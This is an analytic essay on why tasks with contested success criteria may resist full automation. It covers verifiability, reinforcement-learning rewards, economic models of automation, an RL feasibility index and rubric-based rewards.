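# Which professional tasks resist full automation because their success criteria are contested

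## What makes the success criteria of a task contested

Some professional work has an agreed measure of success, such as whether a bridge carries its stated load. Other professional work has no such measure. For example, two members of a hospital's board can accept the same forecast of what a new ward will cost and whom it will help, and still vote differently on building it.

The success criteria of a task are the standards people use to judge the work and the weight they give each standard. They are contested when the people affected would disagree about them even if they agreed on all the facts. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers now improve AI systems largely by scoring their attempts at a task and training on the scores, which requires a standard to score against. It is an open question whether contested criteria prevent a task from being fully automated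 or only make automating it slower and more expensive. A similar question arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because people may intend incompatible things.

### Tasks, jobs and full automation

Labor economists study automation by task, meaning a unit of work within a job. In a review of attempts to predict automation, the research group Epoch AI gives the economists' usual examples: moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on a piece of information, and resolving a discrepancy. A task is fully automated when a machine does all of it, including the final decision, with no person approving each case. For example, a bank has only partly automated loan processing if a program ranks the applications but an officer decides on each one, and has fully automated it once the program also approves the loans and pays them out.

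Epoch AI distinguishes full automation from partial automation, which makes a worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lets a less skilled worker do the same task. Much of the literature on measuring automatability does not distinguish the three, so a high score on an AI exposure index can be hard to turn into a definite prediction.

The effect of automation on wages and employment also depends on which tasks in the bundle machines take. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, Autor and Thompson (2026) imagine an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to machines. If machines take the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. If they take the inexpert tasks, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages rise while employment holds steady or shrinks. In the slides' examples, the number of US taxi drivers rose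 by 209% between 2000 and 2018 while their relative wages fell, and the number of proofreaders fell by 43% while their relative wages rose.

"Lawyer" is too broad a category for asking what resists automation. A lawyer's week includes finding precedents, which a colleague can check in an afternoon, and advising a client whether to settle, which depends on how much the client would give up to avoid a trial.

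### From stated rules to scored results

For most of the history of computing, a task could be automated only if someone could write down its rules. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built their account of the labor market on this limit in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They begin with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Computers, they argue, also carry out stored instructions that fix in advance what to do in every contingency. In their terms, a task is "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if people do not understand the rules well enough to program them.

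The idea that people can have a skill without being able to state its rules comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Autor and colleagues quote: "We can know more than we can tell." Polanyi's example is driving, a skill that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Autor and colleagues class medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others and truck driving as nonroutine tasks, and record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service as routine ones. In their model, computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine analytic and interactive tasks.

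American data were consistent with this. Autor and colleagues matched government descriptions of each occupation's tasks to census and survey records from 1960 to 1998. They ranked task content against its 1960 distribution, so the average worker started at the 50th percentile on every measure. By 1998 the average had risen to the 62nd percentile for nonroutine interactive work and fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive work. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and a good part of it came from changes in the tasks done within the same occupations.

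The model did not cover machines that can learn a skill from examples or from feedback on their performance, without anyone spelling out the procedure. Epoch AI describes how advances in AI began to undermine the division between routine and nonroutine tasks, as tasks that economists had rated nonroutine became more open to automation.

Polanyi's observation concerns how people do a task and leaves open what counts as doing it well. Drivers cannot say how they keep a truck on the road, yet everyone agrees that driving into a ditch is a failure. Conversely, a clerk can compute a welfare payment from a published formula without any tacit skill, while the public argues about whether the formula is fair. "Nonroutine" and "contested" are therefore different properties, and the success of learning systems on nonroutine work does not by itself show that they will succeed on contested work.

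Reinforcement learning made scoring central to training. A model attempts a task, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this over many attempts. The reward can come from three kinds of source.

- A **verifiable reward** comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem the check may be an answer key, and for a program it may be a test suite, a set of trial inputs with known correct outputs.
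- A **preference reward** comes from people's choices. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, developers fit a second model to predict those picks, and the second model's prediction serves as the score.
- A **rubric reward** comes from a weighted list of criteria, much like a teacher's marking scheme. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weights turn the marks into a score.

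A memo advising a company on a contract can be graded in several ways. An automatic check can confirm that every case it cites exists. A preference reward can capture which of two memos lawyers prefer, without their reasons. A rubric can award points for naming the governing law, spotting the penalty clause and stating a clear recommendation. In each case somebody has already made choices about the standard, such as what to test, whose preferences to collect or how many points the penalty clause is worth. This is harmless if everyone concerned would have made much the same choices. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a training environment for them. The first of its five conditions for a verifiable task is that everyone agrees what good solutions are.

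### Four reasons why work is hard to check

A task's result can be hard to check for at least four different reasons, which call for different remedies. Researchers often group all these tasks together as "hard-to-verify."

**Cost.** Everyone may accept a check that few can afford to run. Auditors could trace every invoice of a large company back to a delivery, but they check a sample instead. Better tools lower such costs. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), an essay on what language models are good for, points out that a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step of a proof, can verify mathematics that is hard to produce, and that anyone can test a web address by clicking on it. Some costs are harder to reduce because the check is a physical event. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a survey by Wing, an investor in technology companies, describes firms that run their own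 robotic laboratories so that the outcome of an experiment can serve as the reward. Wing writes with an investor's enthusiasm for these firms but concedes that this kind of verification can be slow and expensive.

People may disagree about whether work has succeeded because the outcome that would settle the question arrives too late to be useful. The standard example is research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument that only time can show how much an idea will matter, since even peer review often fails to. It also cautions that a task can look uncheckable only because the models that might have graded it were, until recently, too weak to do so.

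**Unstated standards.** Experts may recognize good work, and agree with one another about it, without being able to say what makes it good. Two experienced editors will often cross out the same sentence and give different reasons, or none. Polanyi's point that we know more than we can tell applies to judging work as well as doing it. Preference rewards suit such tasks well because people only have to choose the better output, without explaining why.

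The success criteria of a task can be contested when the parties want different things from the work. For example, a traffic engineer might redesign a junction in a way that saves commuters four minutes but makes one street noisier for its residents. Everyone can measure the minutes and the decibels, but it is hard to decide how much extra noise the saved time justifies.

Published taxonomies tend not to separate this last case from similar ones. *LLM's Verification Problem* sorts tasks by whether verification is cheap, expensive or subjective. "Subjective" can describe both the editors, who share a standard they cannot articulate, and the commuters and residents, who have no shared standard. *LLM verification* (2025), an economist's notes on the same subject, classes verification as cheap where the truth lies in human judgment, since one can ask a person, and expensive where the truth lies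 in the world. This division is useful for many purposes, but it classes the road junction as cheap to verify. Asking a resident and a commuter produces two different answers, and asking more people does not show which one the engineer should build to.

### The test for contested criteria

One question picks out contested criteria from the other difficulties: would the disagreement survive agreement on every fact?

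If two doctors disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumor, their disagreement is factual, and a biopsy would settle it. Now suppose they agree that it is a tumor, that surgery carries a 10% risk of death, and that without surgery the patient will live about three more years in growing discomfort. One doctor would still operate and the other would not. No further test would settle this, because they disagree about how to weigh a chance of early death against years of discomfort, and the patient may weigh them in a third way.

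The test is a thought experiment, since nobody has every fact. A workable substitute is to give both parties the same probabilities and the same list of consequences, ask them to suppose that these are right, and see whether they still disagree. This method has three complications.

"Every fact" has to include logic and arithmetic, because people who share evidence and values can still reach different conclusions when one of them makes a mistake. Correcting the mistake resolves their disagreement.

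People also do not always argue about their real disagreement. Someone who thinks a product should stay off the market however small the risk may find it easier to dispute the size of the risk. The dispute then looks factual, and it may persist through more studies because none of them address the real objection. Asking both sides to assume the same facts, then seeing whether they still disagree, is a fairly good way to expose this.

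Finally, whether a task's success criteria are contested depends on whose views are counted. Specialists may agree almost perfectly on what good work is, while the people who live with the results do not. The actuaries at an insurance company can share one standard for a good pricing model, and customers whose premiums it doubles can reject that standard without misunderstanding anything. The views of the people affected count too, so agreement among the experts who write an answer key does not show that the criteria are uncontested.

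Real tasks mix all four difficulties, as judging applications for medical research grants shows. Repeating an applicant's experiments to check the preliminary results would be expensive. The panel may not know for a decade whether a project was worth funding. Experienced reviewers rely on a sense of promise that they cannot fully explain. And the panel has to choose between a likely small gain for a common disease and an unlikely cure for a rare one, which means deciding how much weight to give each group's suffering. A system that repeated experiments cheaply and forecast outcomes accurately would remove much of the panel's work. The panel would still have to make that last choice, which might become more conspicuous because reviewers could no longer attribute their disagreements to scientific uncertainty.

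The mixture also means that a check can work perfectly even when the criteria it applies are contested. A test suite can establish that the software computing welfare payments follows the official formula to the cent, but people who agree that the software passed can still disagree about the formula.

### An example: whether to release

Risk acceptance is the decision that a known remaining risk is tolerable given the benefits of taking it. Professionals commonly make this decision in engineering, finance and medicine, and a simple version shows where facts can no longer settle it.

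A company has a new version of a system ready to release. Its engineers estimate a 1% chance that the release will lead to a failure costing $50 million. Delaying it for another round of work would remove that risk but cost $1 million in lost business. Everyone involved accepts these figures.

The owner multiplies the 1 percent chance of failure by the $50 million of harm it would cause and gets an expected harm of $0.5 million. That is less than the $1 million cost of waiting, so the owner releases. A second person, perhaps speaking for the customers who would suffer the failure, thinks a dollar of harm to them should count three times as much as a dollar of the company's lost business. With that weighting, the expected harm is $1.5 million, which exceeds the cost of waiting, so the right decision is to delay.

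Neither has made an error. Releasing and waiting come out equal at a weight of 2, which is the $1 million cost of delay divided by the $0.5 million expected harm. Anyone whose weight is below 2 should release, and anyone whose weight is above 2 should wait. More testing could refine the 1%, and better accounting could refine the $50 million, but no further fact about the system would determine whether the weight should be 1 or 3.

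Facts about the system still matter a good deal, because they determine whether the difference in weights has any effect on the decision. The same two people, with the same weights, agree completely when the chance of failure is low enough or high enough:

| Chance of failure | Expected harm, weight 1 | Expected harm, weight 3 | Break-even weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.25 million | $0.75 million | 4 | Both release |
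| 1% | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | 2 | They disagree |
| 3% | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | 0.67 | Both delay |

With these weights, the two people disagree only when the chance of failure is between about 0.67% and 2%. Outside that range, a machine that got the probabilities right would satisfy both, despite their different values. So a task with contested criteria can still contain many cases that nobody would contest. How many depends on how far apart the weights are and how often cases fall near the disputed range.

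A difference in how two people weight a loss sometimes reflects a difference in the facts they considered. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt the company and put 400 people out of work, then $50 million understates the harm, and a cautious manager who gives the loss three times the weight may be counting consequences that the owner left out. The remedy is to add those consequences to the estimate and ask both people again, and only the difference that remains counts as contested.

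A more ambitious version of the objection, which holds that the weights are facts about people, still leaves contested choices open. A survey could find out what weight each affected person gives to the harm, and the company could use the average. But somebody would have to decide whom to survey, whether a customer's answer should count as much as a shareholder's, and whether to average at all when a few people stand to lose far more than the rest. The owner and the customers' advocate would probably disagree on these points for the same reasons they disagreed on the release. Averaging the answers also would not settle who has the authority to accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

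### Two older accounts of the same difficulty

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) gave the name "wicked problems" to the problems that planners face in social policy, such as where to put a highway or what to do about crime. They argued that a society of many groups with different aims has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy cannot be correct or false in the way that the answer to an equation can. They added that talk of "optimal solutions" makes no sense without severe qualifications.

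The qualification describes quite well what a designer of rewards does. If the designer fixes the weight on harm in the release example, whether at 1 or at 3, there is an optimal solution that a spreadsheet can find. Rittel and Webber deny that the problem itself comes with the weight attached. Their claim is about policy for a whole society and should not be extended to all professional work, since most of what a structural engineer does in building that highway is not wicked.

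Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argues that some disputes about the proper use of a term are genuine even though no argument can resolve them, since every side has respectable arguments and evidence. For example, people who dispute whether a picture is a work of art disagree about how to use the term "work of art", whereas people who dispute whether it is painted in oils or in tempera agree on what would settle the question.

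Gallie's illustration is an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. It has no points system or official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Bowling can be good in its speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team must give some importance to each quality, but the teams and their supporters differ in how much. One side admires a fast attack, another prizes accuracy, and each sincerely regards its own team as the true champions. Gallie draws several conditions from the example. The concept must express approval of an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts in different orders without absurdity. Each side must also recognize that others use the term differently and have some grasp of their criteria. The supporters see the same balls hit the same pins but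 give different weights to the qualities of the bowling. Their disagreement has the same structure as the release example, but it concerns style rather than money.

Gallie considers the objection that the teams may not really disagree. On this view, one is trying to be the best at fast bowling and another the best at straight bowling, and the argument would vanish if they stopped using one word for both. Gallie answers that the teams all accept an admired earlier team or tradition as the model of how to play, and each is trying to carry on that achievement as it understands it. This answer may not work for every concept on Gallie's list, which includes democracy and the Christian tradition. But the objection has less force for tasks than for words. Two people who argue over whether a system is "safe enough" can agree to distinguish "safe for the average user" from "safe for the most vulnerable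 user". That would clear up any confusion over the word, but they would still have to make a single decision about when to release the system.

Another of Gallie's conditions is that the achievement must be "open", meaning that it can change considerably with circumstances in ways nobody can specify beforehand. A dark alley or a slow floor may bring out a virtue in one team's play that no one had thought to look for, and that a marking scheme drawn up before the match would omit. If professional work is open in this way, agreement on a list of weighted criteria today does not guarantee agreement on how to judge next year's cases, and whoever maintains the list will have to keep consulting the people who disagreed about it.

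## The view that AI automates what can be checked

On one view, the more easily someone can tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one, the sooner a machine will do the task. The argument is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so a shortage of scores limits how much a model can learn.

Some tasks can be scored much faster than others. A test suite that takes two seconds to run can produce about 43 million scores a day on a thousand machines, while a panel that judges medical research grants may wait ten years for a single score. Even an AI system that learned a thousand times as much from each score would learn to judge grants far more slowly than it learned to program.

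### Karpathy's three conditions and Wei's five

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a compact version of the view in his November 2025 blog post *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether a person could specify the task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. This is the limit that Autor, Levy and Murnane described. Karpathy argues that the best question today is whether the result can be verified, because developers now write down an objective and use training to search for a program that meets it.

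A task suits this kind of training if the model can start a new attempt (the environment is resettable), make many attempts (it is efficient) and have each one scored automatically (it is rewardable). If a task doesn't meet these conditions, a model has to improve at it by generalizing from other tasks, which Karpathy treats as a matter of luck, or by imitating people, which he calls a weaker means. He expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

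In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turns the idea into a law. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
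3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. The problem comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guessing and checking. A program can measure any candidate immediately, so the system can keep guessing for as long as the computing budget lasts. People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or good test cases.

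The record so far fits the law. Accuracy on SWE-bench, a test of AI coding tools, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a single year, according to figures from the economists discussed below, cited in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. Wei observes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have a long record of progress on checkable tasks and very little evidence from other tasks to compare it with.

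Karpathy later added a second explanation for uneven progress. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-written talk digest that he read and posted, gives a rough formula in which a model's strength at a task depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. For example, GPT-4 may have played chess better than earlier models because OpenAI put much more chess into its training data, since chess was no easier to check than before. Laboratories also build more training environments for economically valuable work, such as programming. Models may therefore lag at hard-to-check work partly because developers have chosen to focus on other work.

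### Whether verification requires agreement

Wei's first condition has no counterpart in Karpathy's list. A task is rewardable in Karpathy's sense if an automated process can score it, even if others reject the score. The two definitions lead to the same result for geometry and most programming, but not for contested work.

Karpathy lists the amount of time people spend watching videos among the things on which AI progresses rapidly. A video company can count the minutes automatically and test millions of recommendations a day, so choosing the next video meets all three of his conditions. Companies have automated this task even though it fails Wei's first condition, since many parents, and some of the viewers themselves, would say that another hour of watching is a bad result.

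Wei's explanation of why verifiability matters also relies little on agreement. He argues that the conditions matter because they let a neural network take many training steps with a strong signal in each. Speed, scale, low noise and a graded reward all contribute to that, but agreement does not, provided that somebody picks a standard and keeps to it. In the release example, a system trained on the owner's weight of 1 receives just as clear a signal as one trained on the customers' weight of 3. Both would learn to decide releases, but they would give opposite answers when the chance of failure is 1%.

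Agreement does matter when the scores come from the people who disagree. If half the graders use one weight and half use the other, the same release gets a high score from some graders and a low score from others. The training procedure treats this variation as noise, which people usually reduce by collecting more scores and averaging them. Averaging cancels the graders' lapses of attention, but it leaves their difference in values unresolved and replaces their two weights with a third that perhaps nobody holds.

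The argument from training therefore supports a narrower claim than the law makes. It gives good reason to expect slow progress on tasks that no one can score quickly and consistently. Contested criteria prevent such scoring only if the parties insist on their own standards during training, or refuse to let any one of them set the score.

### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

Economists have built the same idea into models of the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do most of what people can.) The first is the cost of having a machine do the task:

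*cost to automate = entropy of the task ÷ (compute × (public knowledge + proprietary knowledge))*

Entropy here stands for how many things one would have to measure to solve the task, so business strategy has high entropy and data entry has low entropy. The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

*cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience*

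An error in a program can show up within milliseconds, but the outcome of a venture capital investment can take years to appear. Experts make checking easier because they can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it, although they also charge more.

"Agent measurability" is the share of tasks whose cost to automate is below the human wage. "Human measurability" is the share whose cost to verify is below a verification budget, the most anyone will pay for a check. The "verifiable share" is the share that passes both tests. The "measurability gap" is agent measurability minus human measurability.

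In a simple example of how the gap opens, tasks are numbered from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty. As in the paper's simplified version, the cost to automate a task is its number divided by the amount of compute. The wage and the verification budget are both 1, and checking a task costs twice its number. With 0.4 units of compute, machines are cheaper than people on the easiest 40% of tasks, and people can afford to check the easiest 50%, so they can check everything the machines do. With twice the compute, machines are cheaper on the easiest 80%, but people can still check only 50%. The resulting gap of 30 percentage points consists entirely of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

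| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to keep widening because more compute lowers the cost of automating work but not the cost of having a human check it. The cost of checking may even rise, since machines are taking over the routine work through which juniors used to gain expertise. These conclusions depend heavily on leaving compute out of the formula for the cost of checking. The researchers do consider firms that use AI to check AI, which would bring compute back into that formula and make checks cheap, but they warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the same errors.

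Unlike Wei, this model predicts that hard-to-check work will be automated even without affordable checks. A firm that saves money by automating will often deploy the system unchecked and leave others to bear much of the risk, so tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone are automated and done badly. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning output that meets every metric but isn't what people wanted.

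Contested criteria are hard to fit into this scheme because the cost to verify depends on how long the truth takes to appear. In the release example, it may be clear within a week whether the system fails. The formula would then give the decision a low cost to verify, even though the owner and the customers' advocate would still disagree about whether releasing was right. The paper also contrasts what machines optimize with a single "human intent", which leaves out cases where people intend different things.

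Early adoption appears to support the model. Murray reports that businesses first used AI where people could check its output quickly, as in summarizing text, generating images and writing code. There is no objectively best image, but a person who wants a picture for a birthday card can check one at a glance because only that person's taste counts. Output can therefore be quick to check even by an entirely subjective standard, provided a single person sets it. Checking becomes difficult when several people have to live with the same result.

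### Data as a by-product of work

Training data is the main obstacle to automation for Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, how productive machines are at a task depends on the data that earlier work on the task has left behind:

*machine productivity = task coefficient × data^η*

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional batch of data helps less than the one before. Firms use machines for a task once that is cheaper than paying people. Doing the task then generates more data, which makes the machines more productive and leads firms to automate more tasks.

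Checkability enters through the task coefficient. The paper suggests that easily verifiable tasks may accumulate useful data faster for each unit of work, and that long tasks with rare reward signals accumulate it slowly. Small differences in the coefficient can have large effects. If η is 0.5, a task with one tenth of the coefficient needs a hundred times as much data to reach the same productivity.

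Whether machines eventually do every task depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is no greater than 1/η, the economy still needs the tasks that lag, so it keeps producing them and gathers the data to automate them. If σ is greater than 1/η, capital can concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data and leave the others to people permanently. But if data from one task helps automate another, and chains of these spillovers connect the whole economy, full automation follows for any value of σ. With a fixed stock of capital, the process is still slow to finish. The share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law in time, and a long tail of human work remains because machines are too costly for it.

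On this account, contested work would at most be automated later than other work, but that conclusion rests partly on an assumption. Every task in the model has a coefficient above zero, so enough data makes machines productive at anything. The formula comes from research on language models, where more data steadily lowers the "loss", a measure of error. Farboodi and colleagues describe the step from lower loss to higher economic productivity as a substantial assumption, and it is especially large for contested work. Recordings of a thousand hospital boards would help an AI model predict how the next board will vote, but would not show how it ought to vote. A hospital could still let such a model decide, but it would then be adopting the average priorities of past boards.

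### An index of what AI can learn

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to measure how well each task in the American economy suits reinforcement learning (RL). Its RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, a database of American occupations and their tasks. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads each task along with its occupation, because the same words can describe different work. For example, a legal secretary who drafts correspondence mostly follows templates, while a chief executive's letters may have strategic consequences.

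The language model first gives a zero to any task that requires a body, such as laying bricks, because the study is about training environments that exist in software. This removes 43.9% of the tasks. The model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a justification before each number.

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Rare experts who disagree; nothing to inspect | Fully automatic check | 5.2 |
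| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or bodily | All information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on one another | One step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and general | Immediate, at every step | 5.9 |
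| Tool access | Complex software with no scripting | Text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | Quality lies in an ongoing process or relationship | A self-contained product | 6.6 |

The score for a task is the plain average of the eight ratings, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

*index = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100*

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that O*NET rates as important.

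Data entry keyers score highest at 76.1, followed by proofreaders at 75.5 and payroll clerks at 75.2. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2 and construction 7.6.

The paper matches these scores to 94.5 million American job records from November 2025. Feasibility rises from 37.0 for entry-level positions to 42.9 for mid-level ones, then falls to 34.2 for executives. By wage, it rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. The pattern was nearly the same in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The seniority pattern also holds within broad occupational groups, but pay has no clear relationship with feasibility after controlling for seniority.

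Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index is meant to identify tasks a machine could learn to do by itself. The most widely cited earlier measure, which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published in 2024, rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality, a threshold that partial automation can meet. A task counts as E0 if no language model could do this, E1 if a language model could on its own, and E2 if it would need additional software. The usual summary, beta, gives 1 point for E1 and half a point for E2. Two variants, alpha and gamma, give E2 tasks no points and a full point respectively.

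Across all occupations, the two measures agree closely, with a correlation of 0.912 (1 would be perfect correlation). Most of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When the authors recompute both measures using only the 10,011 tasks that pass the physical gate, the correlation falls to 0.379. With gamma in place of beta it is 0.005, and with beta scores from human raters it is −0.102. In office and creative work, then, whether AI saves time on a job is a poor predictor of whether the job scores as learnable on the index. The authors find that the two measures disagree mostly about knowledge and creative work, including that of editors, physicists and medical scientists, where a language model saves time but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

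### What the index assumes about contested work

In the index, disagreement among experts corresponds to the lowest score for verification, one of eight scales, so it has a limited effect on a task's index score. A task that scored 1 for verification and 10 on the other seven scales would average 8.875 and have an index score of 87.5, well above that of any occupation in the economy. Such a task could hardly exist under the rubric, since a verification score of 1 also means that there is nothing to inspect, and the task should therefore score badly for tangible output too. But even if it also scored 1 for tangible output, its index score would be 75.0, about the same as that of payroll clerks.

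The paper justifies equal weights on the ground that a task that is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than one that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. This is a fair reason to treat the two dimensions alike but a poor reason to average them, because it suggests that training needs both. The physical gate exists for the same reason, since high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a task's need for a body. Applying this reasoning to contested standards would mean using the lowest of the eight ratings instead of the average, and the hypothetical task's score would fall from 87.5 to 0.

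The index therefore treats disagreement over success criteria as a matter of degree. The instructions to the language model reinforce this by classing subjective tasks as feasible if someone can break them down into verifiable criteria, the idea behind rubric rewards, and by basing scores on methods that could plausibly exist within five years. However, breaking a task down does not settle a dispute over how to weight the criteria.

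The results for counselors reflect the assumption, though less strongly than they first appear to. The paper's own example of contested professional judgment is the outcome of psychotherapy, yet mental health counselors and marriage and family therapists score about 34 to 36, which is 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. The median is only 28.9 because many occupations consist largely of physical tasks that score zero. Counselors score well below the average of 52.0 for tasks that pass the gate, so the index does mark their work down. They rank above the median mainly because so little of their work is physical.

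Chief executives and musicians are better cases for the view that contested work resists automation. Both rank high on the earlier exposure measure and low on feasibility. The authors' reasons include subjective success criteria and settings that are hard to simulate, but a single average can't show how much each contributes. A chief executive's decisions would be hard to simulate even if every shareholder, employee and customer wanted the same thing from the company.

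Language models produced all of these scores by judging tasks, and no one observed an AI system learning the tasks. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, gave occupation scores that correlated at about 0.97 with the originals. The rubric therefore produces stable answers, but all three models could be wrong in the same way about what counselors or executives do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list validation against actual adoption as work still to do, so testing the view requires separate evidence on performance and employment. They also note that building a training environment is a fixed cost. A firm will pay it only for work it does on a large enough scale, and legal constraints may stop the firm from using the result.

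## The view that judged quality can be trained on

Many researchers who train language models think rubric rewards can overcome the shortage of scores. If most professional work breaks down into points that experts agree on and a judge model can check, few tasks lack a usable reward.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a restaurant in New York City for dinner on a Tuesday with a vegan friend. No answer key could list all the good answers, but every good answer has to name a place that is in the city, is open on Tuesday nights and serves vegan food. Each of these conditions is easy to check.

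On this view, professionals agree about quality more than they seem to. Two tax lawyers may argue over which of two memos is better and still agree that a memo must apply the current statute, mention the filing deadline and warn about the penalty for missing it. An overall preference mixes dozens of such judgments, so disagreement about the whole can hide agreement about nearly all the parts. Teachers have long relied on this underlying agreement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where it turns an examiner's implicit standards into explicit ones that other people can apply. A rubric also reduces cost, because a judge model can apply one expert's list to thousands of answers.

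### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Experts, or a language model working from a reference answer, write a list of criteria for a particular question and give each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
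4. The weights of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight, become its reward.
5. The model trains on these rewards, and the cycle starts again with another question.

For a rubric with *k* criteria, the reward is:

*reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)*

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable across questions with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the answer matches an answer key, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward, so Gunjal and colleagues treat verifiable rewards as a special case of rubric rewards.

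One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weighted 1.0 each in their experiments), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one "pitfall" (0.9), which an answer meets by avoiding a common error. The weights total 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the optional criterion scores 5.0 ÷ 5.3, or 0.94. An answer that recommends the full dose at once, and meets only the essential criterion for the formula and the important one for using the patient's data, scores 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32.

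Partial credit helps when a model is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question on which every answer gets the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If a model succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers per question, the chance that all eight pass or all eight fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. When all eight fail, a rubric can still give them different scores, so the model can learn from the question.

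The method also needs little of the experts' time. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 examples and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a judge model then applied throughout training.

### Gains over other rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a version trained on a judge model's overall rating from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was 7%.

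The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. In another comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training on the plain rating scored 23.9% and training with rubrics scored 35.9%. But training with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer, without any rubric, scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers did about as well, at 32.0%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the information in the reference answer, which a judge can use with or without a rubric.

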